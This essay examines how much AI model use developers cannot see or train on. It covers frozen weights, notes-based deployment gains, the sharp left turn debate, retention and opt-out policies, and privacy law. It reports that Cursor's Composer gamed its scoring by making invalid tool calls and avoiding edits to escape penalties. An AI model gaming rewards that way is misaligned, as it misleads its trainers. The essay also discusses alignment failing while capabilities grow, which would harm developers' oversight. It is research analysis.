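# AI use that developers cannot see or train on

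## Released models, training data and the comparison with human evolution

Companies that develop AI models improve them partly by training on records of how people use them, but they cannot train on much of that use. A business customer's contract may forbid it, a private user may have opted out, the model may run on someone else's hardware, or the only full log may be in another company's software. This matters to AI safety because of the argument that training keeps up with, and shapes, whatever AI systems learn to do once people put them to work. That argument depends on the assumption that developers get a good part of that work back as training data.

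A developer here is the organisation that trains a model, rather than a company that hosts it or builds products on it. A transcript is the record of one use of a model: the prompts, the outputs, the calls to outside tools and their results.

### What stays fixed after release, and what does not

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to calculate output text from input text. Training sets the weights. The developer gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction, and makes those changes. Later stages of training adjust the weights in a similar way to make the model more likely to produce whole answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. When the developer is satisfied, it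 freezes the weights and releases the model.

After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed. Conversations don't change them, so a user's correction affects only the conversation in which it was made. Developers keep the weights fixed partly because they serve the same ones to many customers at once. If the weights changed with every exchange, each customer would need a separate copy, or one customer's information could leak into another's answers. Developers have also tested one particular set of weights, and those tests would not cover a model that had since changed. Developers do release new versions, and some let customers train a private variant on their own data, but each of these requires a separate, deliberate training run.

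A model with frozen weights can still become more useful, because its output also depends on its context, which is the text it receives along with the request. With a product manual in its context, a model can answer questions about a product that did not exist when its training ended. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once, and a new session starts with an empty one. Memory software saves some text at the end of a session and puts it back into the context of a later one. Tools also add text to the context. When a model issues a search query or runs a program, it receives the result and can act on it. The scaffold is the software that supplies the standing instructions, gives the model access to tools, stores the memory, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished. A model running in such a loop is called an agent.

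Suppose a company sets a coding agent to work on its own software. On the first day, the agent runs the company's tests and they all fail. After some searching, it finds a script in an obscure folder that starts the local database the tests need. It runs the script, finishes the job, and adds a line about the script to a notes file. The next morning, the scaffold loads the notes file before anything else, and the tests run at the first attempt. After three months, the file might hold a few hundred such lines, for example on which modules tend to break together or which alarming error messages mean nothing. The agent now does in minutes what used to take it an hour. Its weights haven't changed, so it would lose this improvement if somebody deleted the file.

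This is a deployment-time gain, an improvement in what a released model can do that comes from context, memory, tools or surrounding software while its weights stay fixed. Opinions differ on how far such gains can go. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, pointed out that a person who sees that a belief makes no sense can permanently discard it. Models at the time could build up knowledge only within a context window or during training, and he thought the context window was much the weaker of the two. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that language models still had no equivalent of culture. He suggested that its simplest form would be a giant scratchpad that a model edits as it works, and he asked why models should not write books for other models. The coding agent's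 notes file is a small, local version of such a scratchpad.

Suppose the transcripts from those three months go back to the developer. Its staff and software select the sessions that ended well and turn them into training examples for the next model. That model might then check any company's code for a database script before running tests, even with no note to prompt it. This cycle, in which transcripts or ratings from use become training data for a later model, is called the training feedback loop. The transcripts alone may not be enough. The developer also wants an outcome signal, which is evidence of whether the work succeeded, such as a code change that the company's engineers accepted and merged.

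### The sharp left turn

Whether the loop keeps up with deployment-time gains is relevant to a worry Soares raised in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicted that some team would eventually build an AI whose abilities extended far beyond its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. At the same moment, its alignment (the match between what it pursues and what its developers intended) would prove shallow and fail to extend with them. He called this the "sharp left turn".

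Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced humans with hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to spread their genes. The difference hardly showed while human abilities were modest. Once humans could reason in general terms, they still liked food and sex for their own sake, and they invented contraception. Soares expected the same of AI because many different training situations teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. He argued that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum, and that nothing comparably strong pushes an AI's goals towards the ones its developers prefer. He did not assume that the AI would rewrite itself. Humans outstrip other animals even though they lack the understanding and control of their own minds to do that.

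The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines the event as happening entirely during training, with abilities generalising across many domains "as an AI trains". But humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection among rocket engineers, as Soares remarked, so the evolution that built the human brain played almost no part in the achievement. If AI has a counterpart to this, it could just as well come from what a finished model picks up in use.

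### Pope's argument that the human leap had a special cause

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in an April 2023 essay that human evolution provides no evidence about AI. The essay won a first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and drew rebuttals, including *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts from the fact that in most species, each animal learns a good deal over its lifetime, but all of it is lost when the animal dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection shifts their balance very slightly each time. Fast learning in the brain therefore takes place inside a second, extremely slow learning process, natural selection, whose results do carry over between generations.

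Humans avoid some of this loss through culture, which lets each generation pass some of what it has learned directly to the next. Pope uses deliberately cautious figures to estimate how much difference this made. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to make one. If only one part in ten thousand of what people learn enters the lasting stock of culture, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one evolutionary update, which Pope thinks probably undervalues the brain's updates. The one in ten thousand is also an assumption, but it hardly affects the conclusion, because the retained share would have to fall to around one part in a billion before culture slowed to the pace of evolution.

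On this account, the leap in human capability came from culture rather than from a sudden change in the brain. Brains had improved smoothly for a long time, but the improvement mattered little while each generation's learning was lost. Once culture let people pass on what they learned, the learning they had already been doing began to accumulate.

Pope then argues that AI training has no such store. A developer puts most of its computing power into one large run and keeps the resulting model, rather than running billions of learning steps inside a model, deleting the result, and making one small adjustment to the design. He cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes tuning methods on small models and predicting some aspects of the large model's performance from runs that used a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute. He guesses that all the tuning together used less compute than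 the final run. Researchers have deliberately tried nested learning, and their results give his argument limited support. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more compute on its inner loop than on its outer one, and a later paper reported about the same performance with almost all of the inner loop's compute removed.

Pope raises the objection that developers do throw something away, since they train each new model from scratch. He answers that each leading model uses several times the compute of its predecessor, so old runs could contribute little even if a developer could reuse them perfectly. For instance, if every run used ten times the compute of the one before, all the earlier runs together would use about a ninth as much compute as the newest, which is far from a factor of a billion.

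Pope concludes that to repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective did not mention human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run without outside supervision or intervention. Evolution met the last condition because selection does not intervene when an animal is learning the wrong things. Pope thinks no sensible developer would meet any of these conditions.

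He does not rule out rapid progress, which could come from AI systems doing most AI research or seeking out new training data that gives them new abilities, for example by running fast cycles of biological experiments. He considers the second route riskier because current models get their values and goals much more from training data than from architecture, so a model that chooses its own data could drift from the values and goals it started with. He still thinks the risk is manageable, arguing that training a model to act a certain way in some circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar ones.

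### The claim about deployment, and the premise under it

Pope's argument is about training runs, and an agent that keeps notes does not fit it well. Such an agent improves in use and passes the improvement to its own later sessions without a training run in between, which looks a little like culture. A defender of Pope's position can extend the argument to released models. Developers train models to use tools and long contexts well, so the way an agent learns on the job is a product of training. When the agent does something new with its notes or tools, the transcript goes back to the developers, and the next round of training reinforces what was good and corrects what was not. On this view, training shapes the gains made in deployment, so agents cannot build up a large stock of learning that training does not reach.

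This claim has two parts, and the first can be true without the second. The first is that a developer can train models on tool use and note-keeping, which it can do with exercises it creates itself, without customers' transcripts. The second is the assumption that the developer receives transcripts of the gains.

In an interview with the AI safety podcast host Filan (2023), Pope said that a human brain can adopt a new moral philosophy without any outward sign, which he thought would be a bad property for an AI to have. He was glad that GPT-4's parameters changed only when its developers trained it on "inputs and outputs that are visible to us". That is true of the weights, but a notes file can change without training. Earlier, in a discussion of whether alignment carries over further than capabilities do, Filan had asked whether the idea was that an AI can make big technological advances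 only by gathering data that "we" could also access. Pope agreed, and gave the example of a model that looks up past experiments to help it plan. He said people could inspect which experiments it had loaded into its context.

If the coding agent works for a bank, the bank's engineers can open the notes file whenever they like, but the developer may have only partial access or none. Use is visible when the developer's staff or automated systems can examine its content, and trainable when the developer is both permitted and able to train on the transcripts. Use can be visible without being trainable. For example, a developer might scan the bank's sessions for misuse under a contract that bars it from training on them. Unseen use means use whose transcripts never enter the developer's training, whether or not the developer can monitor it.

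The open questions are how much of what models gain after release comes from use that developers cannot see, and whether training on the use they can see can still keep pace with those gains and shape them.

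## How a transcript gets from a user to a training run

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice when they press the pay button twice, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads four files, changes eleven lines, runs the shop's tests until they pass, and reports that the bug is fixed. For this session to change a later model, its transcript has to reach the AI developer's computers and stay there until a training run uses it. The AI developer also needs permission to train on the transcript, which has to contain something worth learning.

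### From the request to the log

Suppose the agent is Claude Code, a coding tool from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The tool runs on the programmer's own machine and sends prompts and file contents to wherever the model runs. It also stores a plain-text copy of each session on the programmer's disk, for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. The user therefore starts with a full record, but the model's developer may never get one. If the shop uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, Amazon processes the request and any stored text stays in Amazon's environment, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. If the shop runs a model on its own hardware, the request never leaves the shop.

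The next step is inference, the calculation that produces the answer. The computer running the model must hold the whole text in memory during this step but does not have to keep it afterwards. Some business customers have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement. Apart from stated exceptions, the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering, so their transcripts normally go no further than this step.

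Without zero data retention (ZDR), the provider usually logs the text, often for reasons unrelated to training. To detect abuse, OpenAI logs most use of its API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days unless the law or a risk of harm requires longer.

How long a log is stored matters because a log deleted after a month cannot be used in a training run that starts six months later. Anthropic keeps Claude Code sessions for five years if a consumer has allowed training and for 30 days if not. Its statements about business customers differ. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says that it keeps no conversation content by default, except for a few models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, that require 30 days of retention.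 By either account, the text is normally gone after a month.

### Permission to see and permission to train

According to OpenAI's API documentation, the company does not train on data from any API service unless the customer chooses to share it. For most services, OpenAI can keep data for 30 days to monitor for abuse, even when it may not train on it.

After some sessions, Claude Code asks the programmer whether Anthropic may look at the transcript to improve the product. If the programmer agrees, the tool uploads the entire conversation, including source code. Anthropic may keep the transcript for up to six months but is not allowed to train its models on it.

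Consumers can tell OpenAI not to train on their conversations, but if they give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may still train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic applies a similar rule to business customers, so an employee who rates an answer can release a session that the contract would otherwise have kept out of training.

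Permission can also depend on which model the developer wants to train. If Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation, Anthropic may use it to improve its internal safety models even if the user has refused training. The conversation could then help train a model that detects misuse without helping to train Claude. If a consumer refuses training at OpenAI, authorised staff may no longer open the conversation for that purpose, but they may still open it for customer support and legal matters.

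Five grades of visibility cover these cases.

| Grade | What the developer keeps | Can it examine the content? | Can it train on the content? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | The transcript | Yes | Yes | Claude Code on a consumer account with training allowed |
| Stored but barred from training | The transcript, usually for a limited time | Yes, for permitted purposes | No | An ordinary request to OpenAI's API |
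| Processed and then discarded | No text | Only during processing | No | A request under ZDR |
| Reduced to a safety signal or a statistic | A classifier's result, a rating or a usage count | Only by automatic means during processing, if at all | No | Claude Code's records of speed and errors, which contain no code |
| Never on the developer's systems | Nothing | No | No | A downloaded model on the customer's own hardware |

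A single session can fall under two of these grades. Under ZDR, Anthropic discards the text but keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that sort requests by whether they look harmful. OpenAI has built a system with a similar purpose, Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. Such a signal might indicate that somebody is trying to break into a bank, but a developer could not use it to teach another model how an agent fixed a payment bug, because it contains nothing about the fix.

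### From stored text to training examples

A developer that is allowed to train on a transcript first removes details that identify people. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data. Filtering can make a transcript less useful for training. Replacing the customers' names in the shop's transcript does no harm, but if the filter also replaces the order numbers that showed the double charge, a model may no longer be able to learn how the agent found the bug.

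The developer then has to select transcripts, because few contain a usable lesson. Academic datasets give some idea of how few. WildChat is a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildFeedback keeps roughly 3 per cent of them, about 20,000 in which users showed dissatisfaction, asked for corrections or gave similar feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) had to drop about 6,000 of these because they contained only one prompt and one answer, with no reply from the user to learn from.

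*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. About 27 per cent opened a conversation and 40 per cent moved on to a new request. Another 27 per cent tried again with feedback, such as a correction or clarification, and 5 per cent tried again without any. Only 1.25 per cent expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, attempts with feedback made up 83 per cent of messages. Users comment mostly when something has gone wrong. When they move on without comment, the developer can't easily tell whether they were satisfied or had given up.

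People or another model must still grade the selected transcripts. The developer can then use them in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce their answers, or in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Training a model to copy logged answers can make it worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the answers in the WildFeedback dataset. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent. Some of the answers came from older and weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

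Their own method uses the user's reply to work out which parts of an answer were wrong. In one of their examples, a user asks for a plain yes or no on whether water is wet, the model adds a few unnecessary words, and the user complains. The researchers show the model the complaint alongside the original question and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer. Each word, or more exactly each short chunk of text, gets the score

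log [ P(word, given the conversation and the complaint) ÷ P(word, given the conversation alone) ]

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier words of the answer. If the complaint cut the chance of an unnecessary word from 40 per cent to 4 per cent, the score would be the natural logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3, and training would make that word less likely. If the user had instead asked an unrelated question, the probabilities would hardly change and the scores would stay near zero.

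The researchers trained the somewhat larger Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations in this way. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and it gained about 1 to 3 points on tests of following instructions, creative writing, difficult prompts and general knowledge. When trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size, the model gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Training on raw conversations can therefore improve a model, but the effect in these experiments was small.

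Jin and colleagues got larger gains with a different method. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite its poor answers using the user's feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. On a test based on real users' conversations, the model gained 2.5 points without a quality filter and 23.4 with one. Data from 1,268 people also worked better than the same amount from ten, so a developer could lose variety as well as volume if many kinds of user refused to let their conversations be used for training.

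Their comparisons also help to show how much the feedback itself contributed. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing the feedback, it scored 46.3 per cent on the same test, against 52.0 per cent with feedback. On AlpacaEval, which does not involve the original users, the difference was half a point. In another experiment, they replaced scores based on each user's history with generic ones, and the AlpacaEval result fell from 77.9 to 77.0 per cent. Users' requests and an automatic grader accounted for most of the improvement in those tests, while feedback helped more when the aim was to satisfy the people who had given it.

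### Why the outcome matters

A user's reply in a chat shows whether they were pleased, not necessarily whether the work succeeded. The shop's transcript ends with passing tests, which the developer can see because the agent ran them. Suppose that two weeks later the programmer's colleagues remove the fix because it also blocks customers who mean to order the same item twice. The transcript would not record the removal. If the developer counts this transcript as a success, it may train the next model to write the same faulty fix.

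The missing outcome also limits what researchers can test. Jin and colleagues found no public dataset of real users working with a model on difficult reasoning problems, so they used a simulated user. It pointed out roughly where each mistake was in 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps. Training on rewritten solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. This is good evidence that a reliable report of an error helps, even without a correction, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because real users often don't know that an answer is wrong.

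Companies that own the software in which people work can see more of what happens to a model's output. Cursor makes a code editor and trains its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into scores for reinforcement learning. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short chunks of text that models process), updates the model's weights and tests the new version before release. When Cursor compared versions on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

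Even such direct signals can teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts never received a bad score. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers caught this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the scoring in both cases.

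Somebody also has to program the editor to report what the user does with a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with Continue, an open-source coding assistant that did not send back any human feedback. The experimenters modified it to report a success when the user pressed the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and a failure when the user made other edits or let ten seconds pass. Before that change, the model's developer could have stored every suggestion and still not known which ones programmers had used. Acceptance is only an early sign, because a programmer can accept a line and delete it an hour later.

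### The same bug fix by five routes

If the programmer uses Claude Code on a consumer account and has allowed training, Anthropic holds the transcript a day later and may train on it. A year later, Anthropic can still have a de-identified copy, and perhaps a model trained partly on the session. If the programmer withdrew permission after three months, Anthropic would leave the session out of future training, but it would remain in runs already under way and in finished models, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic would not automatically learn that the shop had removed the fix. If the programmer used Claude Code to remove it, the evidence would be in a separate session, and Anthropic would have to match the two sessions after separating both from the user's ID.

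If the programmer has refused training, Anthropic also holds the transcript the next day, but only for purposes such as checking for misuse. It normally no longer has the transcript after a year. However, if its safety software flags a session, Anthropic can keep the session for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If the programmer rates a session with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic keeps it for five years and may train on it.

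Anthropic treats a session through the business API in much the same way. Under its standard terms for Claude Code, it can still hold the transcript the next day and deletes it within 30 days, with similar exceptions. The main difference is that the shop does not have to opt out of training, because Anthropic does not train on business sessions unless the customer allows it.

Under ZDR, Anthropic has no transcript the next day unless its safety software has flagged the session. It has the safety classifier's results and, if the shop has left usage metrics on, some figures on how much the programmer used the tool. A year later, it has at most these records, and it could not reconstruct the eleven changed lines from them.

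In the last route, the shop downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and runs it on its own server with its own agent software. The developer receives nothing unless the shop sends it. The shop can keep the transcript, the tests and the record of the removed fix for as long as it likes, and could use all three to fine-tune its copy of the model.

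## Consumer opt-outs and privacy law

A programmer with a consumer account usually has training switched on, because the large chatbot companies train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. The companies' opt-out terms and retention periods vary considerably.

| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | How a user can refuse | How long it keeps ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
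| OpenAI | Yes | A setting or an online request | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Yes, though users had to confirm a choice | A setting | Up to five years with permission to train, 30 days without |
| Google | Yes | Turning off "Keep activity" | 18 months, or 72 hours with the setting off |
| Meta | Yes | An objection form in the EU, no opt-out in the United States | No fixed period |
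| DeepSeek | Yes | A setting | As long as the account exists |

Anthropic adopted this default only in 2025. Before then, it trained on consumers' chats only if users had opted in, users had sent the chats as feedback, or its safety software had flagged them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, gave users of the Free, Pro and Max plans until 8 October to decide whether to allow training. After that, they had to make a choice before they could keep using Claude. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* gives an earlier deadline of 28 September. It reports that the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on, so a user who pressed the button without reading further agreed to training.

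The permission covers only new chats and old ones that the user resumes. The same update introduced the five-year storage period, which is long enough to train several generations of models on one conversation.

Meta offers the least choice. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although Meta said it would not use deleted chatbot conversations for future training. A year later, the fact-checking site PolitiFact still found no opt-out for people who use Meta's chatbot. The technology site BGR reported that EU users can file an objection that covers both their public posts and their conversations with Meta AI. In a March 2026 addition to its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta clarified that it may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features, which would presumably include messages someone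 else wrote.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek lists training among its uses for what people type, and stores the text in China. Its app has a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and *DeepSeek*, a guide from the security company Kaspersky, explains how to turn it off. The blogger cncsmonster found that DeepSeek's privacy policy also includes a right to opt out of training, as described in *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?*

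### Temporary chats, deletion and feedback

A user who allows training can keep a single conversation out of it by starting a temporary chat. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes but does not train on it unless the user saves it as an ordinary chat. Anthropic does not train on "Incognito" chats, even when the training setting is on. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Its human reviewers may read them during that time to protect users and the public.

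Deleting a chat is fully effective only if the user does it before the company separates the chat from their account. OpenAI promises in its *Europe privacy policy* to remove a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it has already stripped the chat of identifying details and separated it from the account for training. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals.

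When a user opts out, OpenAI's promise not to train on their conversations covers only new ones, whereas Anthropic also excludes old ones.

Sending feedback can give a developer conversations that the user has otherwise withheld. If somebody who has turned off Keep activity sends feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, and may use it to improve its models. According to an October 2025 version of an Anthropic help page, the data Anthropic receives with a rating excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat. Anthropic might therefore receive a rated agent session without the documents the agent was working on, which would make it hard to learn what the agent did right.

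Users of agents give up more when they refuse training. Gemini can carry out tasks with a remote browser and a remote computer, and can connect to the user's email and documents in Google Workspace, but only while the Keep activity setting is on. Somebody who wants Gemini to sort their inbox therefore has to let Google keep the activity and train on it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on the full environment it works in. Opting out in ChatGPT's settings does not change that control.

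### The Stanford comparison

The most systematic study of these terms is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2025). They compared Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, collecting 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coding them by hand against a scheme drawn mainly from California's privacy law. Details were often in help pages and product notices rather than a company's main privacy policy, so they needed six documents for OpenAI alone.

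The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default, after accounting for Anthropic's change. The evidence for Amazon is thinner than for the others because its privacy policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may review and keep conversations to develop its services, "including AI models". Their table of practices therefore marks Amazon's default as not specified.

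Business customers got the opposite default, which King and colleagues call a two-tiered system. They also found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep some or all chats indefinitely, and that only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal detail, such as names and phone numbers, before training on chats. Other companies may do this without mentioning it in the documents reviewed. Anthropic now describes such filtering.

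The study compares what the companies permit themselves to do, and a company that reserves the right to train on every chat may train on very few. The study is therefore good evidence about the default, but it cannot show how many chats are used for training.

### How many people refuse

There appears to be no published figure for the share of users who opt out at any of these companies. King and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, because research on defaults in general shows that people seldom change them, especially when the setting has no visible effect. That supports a guess that few users opt out where the setting is in a menu, but it isn't enough to estimate a percentage.

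Opt-out rates from other industries are a poor substitute for data on AI training opt-outs. iPhones, for example, prompt users to allow or refuse tracking across other companies' apps for advertising, and both answers are equally easy to give. ChatGPT users have to find the training setting themselves. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up falls between the two, since users had to respond but one answer was already selected. People may also make different choices about their conversations than about their browsing data.

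Even a reliable figure for the share of users who opt out of training would not show what share of text the developer loses. Suppose that 15 users in 100 opt out, and that they write four times as much on average as the others because many are programmers who use the model all day. They would produce 60 of every 145 units of text, or about 41 per cent. If they were light users instead, the developer might lose almost no text. Only the developer could work out the actual share, using its own records.

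### How European law removes data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful basis for each purpose for which it uses personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Under its terms, for example, Google relies on its contract with the user to process and answer a question put to Gemini. It relies on "legitimate interests", a basis that does not need the user's agreement, to train on the same text. It asks for consent to train on voice recordings, and does not train on them by default. OpenAI also relies on legitimate interests for training.

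In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out three tests a developer must pass to justify training on users' personal data by its own interests. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and improving a chatbot can qualify. Second, the processing must be necessary, so a developer that could reach the same result with less personal data, or none, would fail. Third, the users' interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's. A regulator would ask whether users could reasonably expect the training, what harm it might do them, and what the developer has done to limit that harm, such as offering an easy opt-out.

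The Board left national regulators to decide, case by case, whether training on chats is lawful. It said that if a developer trains a model unlawfully and the finished model still contains personal data, the breach can make later use of the model unlawful too, and a regulator can even order the developer to erase it. But if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from the model is insignificant, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation.

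A separate rule, purpose limitation, bars a company that collects data for one purpose from later using it for an incompatible one. The rule has little effect on new chats because developers now name training as a purpose from the start. It is a greater obstacle to training on older material, such as emails or documents that people stored with a company before it built a chatbot. King and colleagues found it hard to tell from the policies whether data from one product was used to train another, and they expect the boundaries between products to blur further as agents read across email, documents and images.

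When a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, the GDPR's right to object works something like an opt-out. A person may object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Anthropic repeats this exception in its policy on training data. It also warns that requests about training data are complex to carry out and that it may decline one if it has a lawful reason.

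Special-category data are the hardest to reconcile with training on chats. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters. A company cannot process this information on the basis of legitimate interests alone; it also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent. People often tell chatbots such things, with more context than they would put in a form. King and colleagues give the example of a user who reveals that they have HIV and how they got it. DeepSeek asks people not to enter sensitive data, but the request does little to prevent it. A cautious developer would have to find and remove those passages or drop the whole conversation, and would therefore lose many chats about illness, faith and relationships.

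Italy's data protection authority has gone furthest in applying these rules to a chatbot. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. OpenAI restored the service after making several changes, including giving people a way to object to training. In its final decision, in December 2024, the authority fined the company €15 million, partly because it had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The decision also required a public information campaign, but it did not require OpenAI to delete a model. OpenAI appealed, and news reports in March 2026 said that a court in Rome had annulled the fine. The 2023 order had a more lasting effect than the fine because the opt-out remained.

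In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed a GDPR clause confirming that a company may rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis for developing and operating AI. The company would still have to weigh its interests against users' rights, and users would get an unconditional right to object. Another clause would permit special-category data that remain in a dataset despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The clauses have no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them. They might change less than their critics and supporters expect, because Google and OpenAI already train on the basis of legitimate interests. They would strengthen the right to object, however, because current law lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons.

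### Health, education and children's data in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy law gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data, and to limit the use of sensitive data, but it does not prohibit companies from collecting chats. The Federal Trade Commission has occasionally made companies that improperly used personal data delete both the data and the algorithms built on it. King and colleagues count three such companies, and none was a large developer of language models.

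The stricter federal rules cover particular sectors. The health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and the firms that process records for them. Those firms may use patients' records only as the law and their contracts allow. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations in its ChatGPT for Healthcare workspaces, such as a doctor's questions about a patient's blood test. HIPAA generally does not apply when the patient pastes the same result into a personal ChatGPT account, and OpenAI may then train on the conversation unless the patient has opted out.

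FERPA, the federal law on student records, similarly lets a school share records with an outside company that acts as a "school official", but the school keeps control of them. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* give Anthropic this role and forbid it to train on what teachers and other school staff enter or on Claude's answers. The school's agreement does not cover a pupil who does homework on a personal chatbot account.

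For children under 13, federal law requires online services to get a parent's permission before they collect personal data. Rules that the Federal Trade Commission revised in 2025 require a separate permission before a service passes a child's data to another company to train AI. Teenagers have much less protection, and how their data is used depends largely on each developer's policies. In the comparison by King and colleagues, Anthropic did not accept users under 18, Microsoft did not train on chats from users it knew to be under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted teenagers without describing any separate treatment, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats too.

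### Chats that a court made OpenAI keep

The law can also require a developer to keep text without making that text available for training. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its lawyers wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence that the chatbot reproduced the newspaper's articles. On 13 May 2025, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

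The order covered chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that should have expired within 30 days. It also covered API customers' logs, except those of customers with a zero data retention arrangement. OpenAI said it stored this material separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it, to meet legal obligations. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already preserved.

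OpenAI could thus still have a chat in the autumn of 2025 that its user had deleted in June. The order required OpenAI to store the text as evidence but did not give it permission to train on it. OpenAI's promises about training on deleted chats, temporary chats and business data still applied. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, so opposing lawyers could study chats that OpenAI might not have had permission to train on.

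### What developers may still train on

Developers can still train on a great deal of consumer data. An adult who has never opened the privacy settings supplies ordinary chats and, depending on the company, uploaded files, images, coding sessions and records of tasks carried out by agents. In the United States, this can include what people write about their own health, money and families. The consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not prevent these companies from training on how an agent solved a difficult problem if the customer used a personal account and left training on.

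The losses are greater in some subjects than in others. Programmers who allow training can make up for those who refuse, because both groups ask for similar work. In medicine and teaching, the developer may have many conversations with patients and pupils but few from the hospital and school systems that doctors and teachers use. The developer may see what the model advised a patient but not the hospital records that show whether the treatment worked.

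## Business contracts, zero data retention and safety monitoring

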